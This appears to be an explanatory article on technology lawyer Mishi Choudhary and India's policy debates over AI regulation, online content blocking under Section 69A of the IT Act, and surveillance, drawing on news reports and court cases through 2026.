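# Mishi Choudhary on AI regulation and technology policy in India

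## Mishi Choudhary, SFLC.in and India's debate over an AI law

Mishi Choudhary is a technology lawyer who practises in New Delhi and New York. In 2010 she founded SFLC.in, a digital-rights organisation in New Delhi. Indian newspapers have often quoted her on technology policy, including how India should regulate artificial intelligence. India has no general AI law. The government said in 2023 that it was not considering one, said in late 2025 that it did not need one at that stage, and by October 2026 was saying that the risks of AI called for one. The dates of Choudhary's remarks therefore matter, because a comment from 2024 responds to a government position that has since changed.

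### Career and posts

Choudhary began as a litigator in the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court of India. In 2006 she joined the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC) in New York, which gives free legal help to developers of free and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share under its licence. She became its Legal Director in 2015. Her clients included the Free Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation, Debian, the Apache Software Foundation and OpenSSL, according to the notice SFLC (2022) published when she left. She also built up SFLC's practice on codes of conduct, the rules a software project sets for how its contributors treat one another, and served as a mediator under the Linux kernel community's code.

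She continued to work on court cases in India during those years. The Indian magazine Open (2017) profiled her as one of the lead counsels in the Shreya Singhal case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a section of India's main internet law.

SFLC.in began as the sister organisation of the similarly named New York centre. Its lawyers work on constitutional law, free speech, software licensing, internet governance, privacy and data protection. According to *Mishi Choudhary*, a biography from the free-expression network IFEX, SFLC.in also brings court cases, trains legislators and policymakers, helps developers of free software, and runs public trackers of internet shutdowns and of censorship in India. It holds special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council, a form of accreditation for non-governmental organisations.

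Choudhary probably holds no office at SFLC.in today. SFLC.in's *Know Our Team* lists her as founder and records that she served as President and Legal Director until 2017 and then resigned. It also lists the current governing body, with Satish Babu as president, and a separate advisory board, and she is on neither. The IFEX biography, which dates from August 2022 or later because it mentions a job she took that month, calls her "Founder and Board Member". Neither page is dated, and one may be more out of date than the other, but SFLC.in is the better authority on its own board. The press usually calls her "Founder of SFLC.in", which describes what she did in 2010 and does not mean that she and the organisation speak for each other.

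Since August 2022 Choudhary has been senior vice president and general counsel of Virtru, an American data-security company that sells encryption for email, files and cloud services. When Virtru (2022) announced the appointment, it said she would run legal and compliance work, help shape the company's open-source strategy and develop its business abroad. A month earlier Virtru had launched OpenTDF, an open-source project built on its format for encrypting data and controlling who may use it.

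Choudhary's job gives her a professional interest in these questions. A company that sells encryption stands to gain when the law requires stronger data protection, and one that promotes its own open-source format has a stake in how governments treat open software. But her commitments on both subjects predate the job. In 2017, the magazine Open described her practice as devoted to online free speech and free software.

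### Two ways to govern AI

India is debating whether to take a light-touch approach to AI, which relies on voluntary guidelines and existing laws, or a statutory one, in which Parliament would pass a dedicated AI law with binding duties and penalties.

A lender's software might, for example, reject loan applicants from one community more often than those from others. Under a light-touch approach, the lender may have promised to follow a set of principles, but an applicant seeking a remedy would have to use a law Parliament wrote for another purpose or complain to the industry's regulator. Under a statutory approach, an AI act could specify what the lender must test and disclose, and how much it must pay if it doesn't.

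The light-touch approach relies mostly on two existing laws. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) is India's main law on online activity and platforms, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 governs how organisations handle people's data. The government expects these laws to deal with problems such as deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video of a person saying or doing something they did not) and the unauthorised use of personal data.

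Both acts have gaps. The IT Act sorts online services into categories such as "intermediary", a service that carries other people's content, and "publisher". A chatbot that composes its own answers fits neither very well. One lawyer interviewed for *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) thought the definitions were "being stretched too thin". The data protection act takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), so throughout this period the government has been relying partly on a law that is not yet fully in operation.

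Even so, the light-touch approach had wide support for a while. Mohanty and Sahu, writing for the think tank Carnegie India, held seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found broad agreement in late 2024 that India did not need a comprehensive AI law "at least for now". None of the industry representatives they interviewed wanted a standalone act, mostly because they thought strict rules would slow innovation. One scholar called that argument a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits companies already in the market. Some lawyers were content to apply existing laws, while others wanted a separate law for harms that emerge once AI is in wide use.

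### Indian AI policy, 2023 to December 2026

In April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, told the lower house of Parliament in a written reply, printed by Analytics India Magazine, that the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI. But MeitY also mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems" in a blueprint it published around the same time for a Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the IT Act.

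The government first tried to control AI in March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, with immediate effect. MeitY also told them to take steps against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of people by an automated system on the basis of a protected characteristic. Companies objected sharply, and MeitY withdrew the advisory and issued another on 15 March. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the second version directed intermediaries to keep bias and discrimination out of their models, label models that were untested or still under development, and change their terms of service accordingly.

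The replacement advisory's legal force is unclear. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) calls it non-binding, while Mohanty and Sahu describe it as still in force. Both can be right if it remains in place only as advice. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory owed more to another agency than to MeitY, which preferred a light-touch approach. If that is right, the reversals of 2024 came at least partly from disagreement inside the government.

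MeitY set out its preference in full on 5 November 2025, when it released the India AI Governance Guidelines. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), they contain seven principles and six areas of recommendations. The guidelines recommend that the government review existing laws for gaps on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI. They also recommend that it set up an AI safety institute, a group to coordinate AI governance, and a committee of experts on technology and policy. For companies, they recommend self-regulation and voluntary safeguards.

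Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie paper and a lead author of the guidelines, contrasted them with the European Union's AI Act, which places binding duties on AI systems according to their risk. Krishnan (2025) reported that comparison and two objections in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, said the guidelines left out job losses, psychological and environmental harm, and market concentration. Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, said companies that ignore the guidelines face no legal consequences, and called for a dedicated law.

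The government still held this position on 19 December 2025, when it told the upper house of Parliament that India could rely on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries, and did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. In January, *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* (Patel, 2026) described this as a gamble.

Binding rules came a month later, but under the IT Act. Since 20 February 2026, intermediaries have had specific duties on deepfakes and other realistic AI-generated material. *AI laws and regulation in India*, by the law firm CMS, identifies these as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. They cover only intermediaries, so a bank that uses AI to score borrowers, for example, has no duty under them for that use. The light-touch approach can therefore produce binding rules, as long as the subject falls under an older act.

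On 11 June 2026 the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specific to AI, because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Nadkarni noted that this seemed to contradict earlier policy and suggested that the government might add AI provisions to a long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. That would make the two approaches harder to distinguish, since Parliament would create binding AI duties without a separate AI act.

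Financial regulators had already acted. In early June the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks they faced from the most advanced AI models. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that banks buy from others.

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him asking his department for a "regulation-focused consultation paper" that treated safety as the most important point, and reports that he was particularly concerned about deepfakes. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that India needed a "techno-legal solution" combining technology with regulation, and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the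 risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reports that the paper would be the foundation of that framework.

Two weeks later, at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation. He was vaguer than before about timing, saying that the paper would come in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes observed that he gave no date, set out no draft obligations and did not explain his change of position. The next day the Malayalam-language daily Mathrubhumi reported the announcement as the start of consultations on legislation.

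The month ran out in early November. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry cited recent advances in AI models as the reason. The minister favoured a law, but the government has not yet published proposals that could be compared with Choudhary's. The consultation paper would only ask for views, and a bill would still have to follow.

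### What survives of Choudhary's remarks

Much of what Choudhary has said about AI rules appears as short quotations in news reports. Her opening statement at an SFLC.in event on AI on 25 November 2024 is among the more substantial. The Quint's *SFLC.IN Hosts Dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes three sentences of it. The Quint was the event's media partner, and Choudhary uses "we" in those sentences to describe SFLC.in's work on AI since 2018, so she speaks more directly for the organisation there than in her comments to newspapers.

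SFLC.in has posted summaries of three of Choudhary's newspaper comments, and they contain very few of her exact words. *Deepfakes in poll season*, about an India Today report of 31 May 2024, quotes one phrase. *Stringent regulations could hinder growth of AI in India* quotes two fragments from The Hindu. *India needs better regulatory oversight for AI, not a new law* gives a long list of obligations that Choudhary put to The Hindu BusinessLine, but quotes only the words "algorithmic discrimination". The rest is paraphrase, which is good evidence of the topics she raised but weaker evidence of how firmly she spoke about them.

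Records of her talks can contain even less. For the 2016 conference in Berlin, re:publica's *Mishi Choudhary* provides her biography but no text of the talk. An op-ed under her own name is better evidence than any of this because it gives her argument at length and in her own words.

BusinessLine reported in its headline that experts wanted better oversight and no new law, while India Today reported that experts wanted India to develop regulations specific to AI. Choudhary was among the experts in both reports, but the headlines summarize group views, so neither shows what she herself thinks about a statute. Her two firmly dated remarks, from May and November 2024, came before the guidelines, the deepfake rules and the minister's call for a law, so they can't be read as her opinion of any of them.

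## What Choudhary says AI rules should require

In her surviving comments, nearly all from 2024, Choudhary asks for specific duties on companies and updates to existing laws. She neither calls for a separate AI act nor rules one out.

### Her remarks up to the end of 2024

Choudhary was criticising unclear rules before AI became the subject. She told the Economic Times that the government was "unable to either protect the rights of its citizens" or give businesses a clear and supportive environment. The article was about a draft law affecting startups in fields from cryptocurrency to online pharmacies. She probably said this in 2018, because SFLC.in's press archive lists the undated article beside coverage of that year's Supreme Court ruling on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme.

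She made a similar complaint about AI in India Today's report of 31 May 2024. According to SFLC.in, she said that two government advisories on AI, presumably those of March 2024, lacked the concrete detail needed to implement them, and she asked for "a more thoughtful regulation" that did not impede innovation. The first advisory applied to AI products that were "under-testing/ unreliable", and developers would have struggled to tell from that phrase whether their products needed permission.

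At about the same time, she told The Hindu that the government should be prepared to "update existing laws" in the public interest and to prevent future harm from AI. She also said that regulation "must be dynamic", so that organisations deploying AI systems build AI principles into their work. SFLC.in's summary is undated, but The Hindu's *Overly strict regulations could hinder AI growth in India, caution experts*, which seems to be the same article under a different headline, mentions the March advisory and a court hearing due in July. That places her comment between March and July 2024, most likely in June.

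Choudhary refers to organisations "deploying" AI, so a hospital or bank that buys an AI system would have duties, as well as the companies that build models. She may have used "dynamic" to mean rules that officials can revise quickly, which would favour ministry rules over an act of Parliament, or she may only have meant that the law should keep up with the technology.

On 25 November 2024 Choudhary opened SFLC.in's *AI in Focus* event in New Delhi, where two panels discussed generative AI and open-source technology. She called for "proactive and pro-innovation regulations, but not at the cost of human rights, equity", or environmental sustainability. The Quint and Outlook Business' *SFLC.IN Hosts Dialogue Around AI Risks Regulations and Licensing* printed the same words. In this statement she set out her priorities but didn't name any particular duty.

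Choudhary was more specific with The Hindu BusinessLine, probably in December 2024, although SFLC.in's summary is again undated. She said that even a light-touch approach should focus on obligations covering:

- safety
- transparency towards consumers
- reporting
- clearer privacy safeguards
- protection for performers and deceased celebrities
- election integrity
- a bar on "algorithmic discrimination" against consumers.

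This doesn't show that she endorses the light-touch approach, since she could have been setting a minimum for a government that had already chosen it.

Several items on the list closely match laws that California passed in September 2024. One requires performers' consent before a company replicates their voice or likeness with AI, and another bars commercial use of a dead performer's replica without the estate's consent, as Fortune (2024) reported. A third clarified that personal information can include information stored by AI systems, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Others dealt with election deepfakes. Choudhary practises partly in New York and could well have had these laws in mind, but SFLC.in's summary mentions no foreign law. "Algorithmic discrimination" is also a central term in Colorado's 2024 AI act, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because MeitY had raised the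 same problem that March.

### The obligations and existing Indian law

Choudhary's list consists of headings, so what each one would require of a company is partly a matter of interpretation.

A safety obligation would presumably make companies test an AI system before releasing it and fix the faults they find. Indian law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 and the general law of negligence govern product liability. Developers may be liable if their systems malfunction, produce unsafe outputs or operate without safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to test, but it does not require them to test and show the results. Chandan, Hardik Choudhary and colleagues (2025) point out in *TMT 2025* that consumer law applies only if an AI system counts as a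 product or service from the customer's point of view.

Transparency would mean telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated material. India now requires part of this. The replacement advisory of March 2024 asked intermediaries to mark deepfakes with metadata or an identifier, according to the law firm ELP (2024). On 10 February 2026, MeitY amended the rules under the IT Act to make labelling compulsory. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes duties on intermediaries to label synthetic material, record where it came from and detect violations themselves.

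The labels must be clear and prominent, but they have no fixed size. The October 2025 draft would have required them to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip, but the ministry dropped this from the final version, according to the law firm Freshfields. Labels must also be permanent, the German broadcaster DW reported. The rules prohibit synthetic content, even if labeled, that creates false documents, shows intimate images without consent, or falsely depicts people or events in a way likely to deceive. The rules bind only intermediaries, so they don't require other businesses to tell customers when they use AI.

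A reporting requirement could mean notifying a regulator of serious failures or submitting the results of safety tests. India has no general requirement of this kind for AI. The data protection act will require organisations to report breaches of personal data, but a model can give dangerous advice without leaking anyone's data. The Reserve Bank came closer in June 2026 when it requested cyber-risk assessments, but the request covered only banks and one type of risk.

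SFLC.in paraphrased Choudhary as asking for "clarification" on privacy, which suggests she thought the law already applied to AI but left companies unsure how. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026) lists open questions about generative AI, including the legal basis for using personal data, how long companies may keep it, and what happens if a model accidentally discloses it. Choudhary was also concerned about the state's access to data. While the rules under the data protection act were still pending, she told the Economic Times that they were "crucial for surveillance" and that she hoped the government would reconsider them, according to SFLC.in's *EU's landmark AI Act has the world watching with a hawk eye*.

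Indian courts already give performers some protection. Chandan and colleagues describe how a famous actor obtained an order in 2023 against the unauthorised use of his likeness by AI. The singer Asha Bhosle went to the Bombay High Court in 2025 over a clone of her voice. But someone has to go to court to get this protection, which is easier for a film star than for a little-known voice actor. Dead performers have less protection. In July 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to stop a film based on the life of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput, holding that his rights of privacy, publicity and personality had ended with his death. A law like California's would therefore change the law in India.

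Election deepfakes fall under the 2026 labelling rules when they appear on a platform, and the ban on deceptive depictions could cover the worst of them. An election-specific duty might add stricter rules during a campaign. It would have to separate deception from satire, which Indian politicians and police haven't done consistently. In May 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised a synthetic video of himself dancing for its "creativity in peak poll season". Kolkata police had just responded to a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, with threats, according to Tech Policy Press.

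At the SFLC.in event, Pamposh Raina of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks suspected fakes, said her team had examined more than 2,200 items in eight months, The Quint reported. She described health misinformation and financial fraud as well as misuse during elections.

Protection against algorithmic discrimination has the least support in existing law. The equality guarantees in India's Constitution mainly bind the state, and India has no general law against discrimination by private companies. MeitY's advisory dealt with bias in AI models, but it was addressed to intermediaries and may not be legally binding. The scope of Choudhary's proposal is also unclear. SFLC.in's summary refers to discrimination "based on characteristics in enumerated fields", which could mean a list of characteristics, such as sex and religion, or a list of sectors, such as credit and housing.

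### A hypothetical lender

Consider a bank whose scoring model approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one religious community and 40 of every 100 from another, even though the two groups have similar incomes and repayment records. The model has no information on religion. But it uses postcodes, and the two communities mostly live in different areas. (This example is hypothetical and doesn't come from Choudhary.)

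Fairness is one of the voluntary guidelines' seven principles, so the bank should take it into account. It might test the model, find the gap and remove the postcodes, but the guidelines provide no penalty if it does nothing. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) criticised the framework for relying largely on industry to regulate itself.

Existing law offers the applicant somewhat more. In its 2003 fair-practices code, the Reserve Bank tells banks not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion when they lend, and to give written reasons when they reject a loan. But a letter citing a low credit score wouldn't reveal that the model rejects one community more often, and the bank could say it never considered religion. The data protection act won't help much either. Once fully in force, it will require the bank to use accurate and complete data for decisions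 that affect people, but the postcodes in this case are correct.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of consumer protection in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, has compared the case with MeitY's advisory. The court relied on a provision of the EU's general data protection law that restricts fully automated decisions. So a country can regulate credit scoring without an AI act, but India's data protection act has no equivalent provision.

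The obligations Choudhary proposes would address the parts of the problem that the applicant can't see. A transparency duty could require the bank to tell applicants that a model had scored them, and a reporting duty could require it to report its approval rates to a regulator. A ban on algorithmic discrimination could then make the bank justify the gap or close it. The ban's effect would depend on lawmakers, because Choudhary's list doesn't settle whether unintended discrimination counts, whether the bank can defend using postcodes if they help predict repayment, who would enforce the ban, or what the penalty would be.

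### Do these duties need a new act?

The labelling rules already bind intermediaries under the IT Act, and a platform that ignores them risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post. Regulators can also write rules for their own industries. Rai (2026) reported in *TRAI & AI* that the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications on 30 October 2026.

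But a ministry or regulator can only use the powers that Parliament has given it. The IT Act's rules for intermediaries can't govern a factory that uses AI to screen job applicants, and neither can the Reserve Bank. Parliament would have to pass a new act or amend an old one to ban algorithmic discrimination across the economy, with penalties. Choudhary's call to "update existing laws" is compatible with amending an old act. Because an amendment is also legislation, her position is closer to a statutory approach than BusinessLine's headline about "not a new law" might suggest.

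Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer and newspaper columnist, favours less new regulation. He has argued that existing laws already cover almost any harm that AI makes worse, including forgery, election interference and bias, because they are broad enough to apply whatever technology someone uses. He thinks India should train regulators in how people misuse AI and in forensic methods for detecting it, rather than pass a new act. In January 2025, he argued in *AI regulation report* (Matthan, 2025) that a MeitY draft's recommendations were largely uncontroversial, but that the draft relied too heavily on principles from the Global North and could hold back India's AI industry.

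His argument works well for forgery, which is illegal whether or not someone uses AI, but less well for the lender. Training might help the Reserve Bank recognise a biased model, but it wouldn't give applicants a right to know how the lender had scored them. It also wouldn't help in industries where no law prohibits the discrimination.

Duggal, the cybersecurity lawyer who criticised the guidelines for having no legal consequences, takes the opposite view. In May 2026 he called the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and said the data protection act was "not at all adequate" either, according to Asianet Newsable. He wanted a dedicated law designed for India rather than a copy of a foreign one. He repeated the argument in June at a summit he chaired and his firm helped organise, The Week (2026) reported. The lending example supports his claim that those two acts have gaps, but it doesn't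 show that a single AI act is the best way to fill them. Parliament could instead add a right to challenge automated decisions to the data protection act, or pass a general law against discrimination that covers both people and software.

Choudhary's remarks fall between these positions. She expects more from companies than current law requires, which separates her from Matthan, but unlike Duggal she hasn't said the new duties must come in a dedicated law. After the guidelines came out, panellists made similar demands, asking for concrete safeguards for critical sectors such as healthcare instead of broad principles (Patel, 2025, *AI regulation in India needs teeth, enforcement of clear laws, experts say*).

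Choudhary is not known to have commented in 2025 or 2026 on the guidelines, the labelling rules or the planned AI law. The labelling rules provide some of the transparency she asked for, but she may not support them, because the same amendments cut the time platforms have to remove content at the authorities' request from 36 hours to three. She has long been wary of giving the government more control over online speech.

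## Censorship, platforms and surveillance

Choudhary has been wary of government control over online speech since at least Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, which the Supreme Court decided on 24 March 2015. The case set the terms on which the government blocks online content today.

### The Shreya Singhal case

Section 66A of the IT Act made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or "menacing" messages online, and some that were only annoying or inconvenient (Bhatia, 2015, *Free Speech Under the Indian Information Technology Act*). Offenders faced up to three years in prison. McCully (2015), in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, counted ten cases of arbitrary use of the section in the run-up to the judgment. In many of them, police arrested people for criticising politicians on social networks. One of those arrested, Renu Srinivasan, had "liked" a friend's Facebook post about the shutdown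 of Mumbai after a politician's death.

India's Constitution guarantees free speech but lets Parliament restrict it on listed grounds, which include public order and the security of the state but not annoyance. The court distinguished discussion and advocacy, however unpopular, from incitement, and held that Section 66A covered all three. It also found the wording so vague that people couldn't know in advance what was criminal and would keep quiet to be safe.

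Choudhary's part in the case may have concerned platforms more than Section 66A. The profile in Open that calls her a lead counsel doesn't name her client. It was probably MouthShut.com, a consumer-review website that Frontline lists among the ten petitioners. SFLC.in's *MouthShut.com (India) Pvt. Ltd. v. UoI* describes the company's petition as a challenge to the government's 2011 rules for intermediaries. MouthShut complained that the rules forced it to censor its users and to settle questions of defamation and copyright that judges normally decide. Police stations were also phoning to demand that it delete content and hand over users' details.

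MouthShut won much of what it wanted. Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries from liability for users' posts, a protection lawyers call "safe harbour". The court ruled that an intermediary loses this protection only if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or a notification from the government or its agency, so a private complaint is no longer enough, according to Supreme Court Cases' *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). But the court didn't say whether the government's notification had to follow the procedure in Section 69A, and the government later used that gap.

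Section 69A lets the central government block content in the interests of India's sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to related offences. LiveLaw's *Shreya Singhal v. Union Of India's Blindspot* reports the petitioners' objections that the section had fewer safeguards than the law on banning books and that secrecy would let the government violate rights undetected. The court upheld the section because the grounds were narrow, the government had to record its reasons in writing, and a committee had to examine each request.

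### How a blocking order works

The Blocking Rules of 2009 set out the normal procedure:

1. A ministry, state government or other authorised body sends a request to the "designated officer", a central government official of at least joint secretary rank.
2. The designated officer tries to identify the person who posted the content or the intermediary hosting it, and sends a notice allowing at least 48 hours for a reply.
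3. A committee chaired by the designated officer, with members from other ministries and the national cybersecurity agency, decides whether the content falls under one of the grounds in Section 69A.
4. The most senior civil servant at MeitY approves or rejects the committee's recommendation.
5. The designated officer orders the platform to block the content in India. Refusal can bring up to seven years in prison and a fine.

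Everyone who requests, reviews or approves a blocking order works for the executive. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting has also been able to order blocks since 2021.

In an emergency, Rule 9 lets MeitY block first and put the case to the committee within 48 hours. According to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), the government usually uses this power when it blocks whole accounts. A separate review committee, also made up of officials, later checks whether orders comply with the law.

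Rule 16 then requires strict confidentiality about requests, complaints and any action taken on them. The author may not receive the notice in step two, because the rules require notice to the "person or intermediary". SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* says that officials always notify the platform and never the author. "Never" may be slightly too strong. In an April order, the Delhi High Court (2026) described an X user whom MeitY had asked for proof of identity, with a possible hearing before the committee, though apparently after his account had become inaccessible.

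MeitY issued about 6,000 blocking orders a year from 2018 to October 2023, about 12,600 in 2024 and about 24,300 in 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *Section 69A IT Act and the expanding architecture of digital censorship*. The 2025 figure is nearly a hundred per working day. A committee of senior officials would probably struggle to look closely at each one.

### Choudhary's argument against secrecy

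Choudhary gave her view of this system in *Sec 69A Was Meant to Defend India's Security*, an op-ed for The Quint. The page is undated, but she probably wrote it in the second half of May 2025, since she mentions the online abuse of India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, that followed the 10 May ceasefire with Pakistan.

During that conflict the government blocked several Indian news organisations, including The Wire, Maktoob Media and 4PM News, and the accounts of individual journalists. X then disclosed that it had received orders to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. Choudhary objected that the government had blocked the news organisations without giving them reasons or a chance to respond, just when people most needed reliable information.

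Choudhary mainly argues that secrecy lets everyone involved avoid responsibility. The government issues an order without explaining it in public. The platform complies because it faces legal penalties if it refuses, and tells the user it can't say more. The user has the strongest reason to object but doesn't know what to object to. Choudhary wrote that "everyone washes off their hands" by saying they are only following the law.

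Choudhary doesn't oppose every block. She called the blocking of Pakistani celebrities "odd but understandable" but objected to a country blocking its own journalists. Some of her evidence is weaker than her argument. She inferred from Meta and Google's silence that they had received similar orders, which is plausible, but companies that had received no orders would also be silent.

A case from the following year complicates her account of the platforms. On 21 May 2026, after a Section 69A order, X blocked the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a four-day-old satirical political movement. Its founder, Abhijeet Dipke, asked the Delhi High Court to make the government produce the order. The judge cited Rule 16 and told Dipke to ask the review committee first, but said the court might consider the question if the committee refused. SFLC.in reported that the judge also said a platform doesn't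 normally have to give a user the order but may choose to.

Choudhary had written that the law prohibits platforms from disclosing orders. If the judge is right, she was too generous to the platforms, and one that tells users it cannot disclose an order is itself avoiding responsibility. But he made the remark at an early hearing and noted that no court had yet settled what Rule 16 requires at that stage.

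### The government's case and the court challenges

There are good reasons for some secrecy. If a false report is stirring up a riot, 48 hours' notice would leave it online while it did the most harm. A published order could draw readers to the material or reveal which accounts the security agencies are watching. An anonymous author can also be hard to notify. The Tribune reported that when the Supreme Court first heard SFLC.in's challenge to the rules in March 2025, the judges initially suggested that officials would notify the author if they could identify them, and otherwise notify the platform.

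Some courts have gone further. In June 2023 the Karnataka High Court upheld orders blocking entire accounts on X, held that notice to the platform was enough, and accepted that confidentiality could justify withholding detailed reasons. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court upheld a temporary block on all of Telegram (Jha 2026, *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A*). The judge reasoned that the "information" the government may block includes an application or platform.

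These arguments justify acting quickly and keeping some orders secret, but not keeping every order secret indefinitely. The Bar and Bench column proposes requiring an official to certify that disclosure would harm a specific security or police interest, with a judge checking the claim in private. Emergency blocks would lapse if the author didn't get a prompt hearing. The Delhi High Court has already ordered the government to give the owner of a blocked satirical website a copy of the order and a hearing, so disclosure is feasible in at least some cases.

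SFLC.in petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2025 to strike down Rule 16 and to read "person or intermediary" as "person and intermediary", so that authors always receive notice. It also asked for figures on how often the government has blocked content without telling the author. SFLC.in's announcement doesn't list Choudhary among the lawyers, and her op-ed refers to pending petitions without mentioning that SFLC.in had filed one. Her argument overlaps with the petition, but the specific remedies are SFLC.in's.

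The court has since joined petitions by the actor Sushant Singh and by Sanjay Sharma to the case, according to One Law Street's *IT Blocking Rules Challenge Before Supreme Court*. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Even after a complete victory, the government would still have another way to get content removed. In 2024 the Home Ministry launched Sahyog, a portal through which central ministries, state governments and police can tell platforms that material is unlawful. A platform that leaves the material up risks losing safe harbour under Section 79. Officials who use the portal don't have to go through the Section 69A committee, and the 2015 ruling's unclear reference to government notifications matters here.

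X challenged the portal and lost in the Karnataka High Court on 24 September 2025. The court held that an American company couldn't claim the free-speech rights of Indian citizens, and that Shreya Singhal didn't apply to the newer intermediary rules because it had dealt with an earlier set. In its analysis, SFLC.in called this a dangerous precedent, and X said it would appeal. The government's lawyer had argued that the number of internet users had nearly quadrupled since 2015, and said the government was considering asking the Supreme Court to review Shreya Singhal.

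According to SFLC.in, he also gave "showing the Nation in a poor state" as an example of unlawful content. That is not a ground in Section 69A, and it could describe much ordinary journalism. Singh (2026) reported in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that officials were increasingly using Section 79 against posts by journalists, activists and political parties. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) recorded further restrictions on social media during the October 2026 protests in Delhi over the conduct of elections.

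Draft rules that the government published on 30 March 2026 would give it still more influence by making safe harbour depend on compliance with official advisories and directions. An intermediary that ignored an advisory like MeitY's March 2024 one on AI could then become liable for everything its users post.

### Surveillance by governments and companies

Choudhary treats state surveillance and commercial data collection as one problem. She developed this view mostly in articles she co-wrote with Eben Moglen, the Columbia law professor who founded the Software Freedom Law Center in New York.

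In January 2018, while a government committee was preparing a data protection law, Choudhary and Moglen argued in *Protecting people rather than data with Data Protection* that the law should give people control over information about them instead of relying on consent. They used the example of a free email service that reads its users' messages. A user can agree to this, but the people who write to that user haven't agreed to it. The user also can't predict how a change in technology or personal circumstances might later make the same data dangerous.

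They wanted companies to keep logs showing people, in real time, who had requested their data and why. They also wanted companies that process data on a large scale to deposit money with a public regulator, which could compensate people after a breach without years of litigation. The purpose of such a law, they wrote, was not to "unleash innovation". Choudhary's 2024 call for "pro-innovation" AI rules has a different emphasis, although she made it conditional on human rights.

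Choudhary and Moglen's remarks about Aadhaar are brief. In 2009 the government set up an authority to give each resident a unique number, using fingerprints and other biometric data to guarantee that nobody has two (Khera, *Aadhaar*, 2019). In 2018 Choudhary and Moglen named that authority, along with the American credit bureau Equifax, as a source of constant news about data breaches. When the Supreme Court limited the scheme later that year, the substantive comments in SFLC.in's press archive came from Choudhary's colleague Prasanth Sugathan, who welcomed the end of private companies' access. These sources don't show whether Choudhary wanted to abolish Aadhaar or only to restrict it.

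She was much more definite about facial recognition. In *Why India must resist facial recognition tech* (early 2020), she and Moglen called for a five-year moratorium on its use in public spaces by both government and business. They were responding to a plan to use passengers' faces as boarding passes and to a trial of the technology at a local election in Telangana. They argued that a camera network connected to such software would leave people with no privacy anywhere. Their strongest argument was that the decision would be hard to reverse, so citizens who trust the present government with the system must also trust every later government and every company that comes to dominate the data business.

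They also described how the state could avoid constitutional limits by letting companies build the infrastructure while keeping access to the data for itself. They therefore wanted one law to protect people from harmful data collection and to cover all government surveillance without exception, including the use of private technology. A separate law would regulate the sale of behavioural data. This is the clearest link in Choudhary's work between distrust of the state and binding duties on companies, because data that a company never collects can't later reach the police.

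SFLC.in has expressed similar concerns, criticising the "flagrant use" of facial recognition in several Indian states and describing the companies leading the AI race as "data miners".

Choudhary had been just as critical of social media companies in an interview for *Understanding Digital Rights in India* (Naeem, 2019). She wanted them to be transparent, to understand local conditions and to find a business model other than "surveillance capitalism". She also criticised large American non-profits for applying their own idea of free speech everywhere, even where online rumours had led to lynchings. She compared the state's internet shutdowns to "a big kill switch" and called them worse than a curfew, because they stop banking and education as well as speech.

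She seems to think platforms should answer for their own conduct, such as how they collect data and make money, but that the state should not be able to make them censor in secret. She hasn't put it in those terms, and regulating a platform's conduct is hard to separate from censoring its users when its algorithm promotes a rumour that one of them wrote.

### A regulator with power over speech

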